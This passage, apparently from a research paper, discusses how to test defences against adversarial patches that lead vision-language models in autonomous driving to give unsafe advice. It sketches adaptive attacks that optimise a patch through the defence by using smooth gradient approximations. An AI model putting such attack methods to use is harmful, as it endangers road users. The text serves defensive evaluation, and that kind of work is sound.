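Testers should show the model an optimised patch and a control patch, each with and without the defence. Suppose the optimised patch causes unsafe advice in 70% of frames and the control, a plain poster, does so in 20%, and the defence changes these rates to 40% and 35%. The defence removed nearly all of the optimised patch's extra effect over the poster, but it made the car less safe beside ordinary posters. The CARLA studies had no control patch, so they could not have detected that increase in unsafe advice.

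Researchers should test a defence against an attacker who knows it and optimises the patch through it. Rounding and thresholds block gradients, so they usually substitute smooth approximations when computing the gradients. Liu and colleagues attacked SAC this way and report that it remained more robust than the alternatives. *PatchBlock* (2026), which proposes a light defence for small devices, assumes the attacker knows the defence and acknowledges that adaptive attacks may weaken it. PAD needs this test most because it checks whether a patch shares information with its surroundings and responds similarly to compression, and the spatial-spectral attack of Liu, Chen and Hu already optimises patches for both properties.

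Testing a defence against printed patches would take more scenes than the ten for which Guo and colleagues printed them. Researchers would need roughly 60 scenes with the defence and 60 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 17%, which is about what PAD achieved on GPT-4o's digital images.

The clean frames should include real stop signs, pedestrians in front of advertisements and other things a defence might remove by mistake. Testers should then let the defended model drive, with the defence's processing time included, and count collisions and unnecessary stops. Tests on recorded frames alone would not show that a defence recovers the right answer two seconds too late for the car to avoid a pedestrian.
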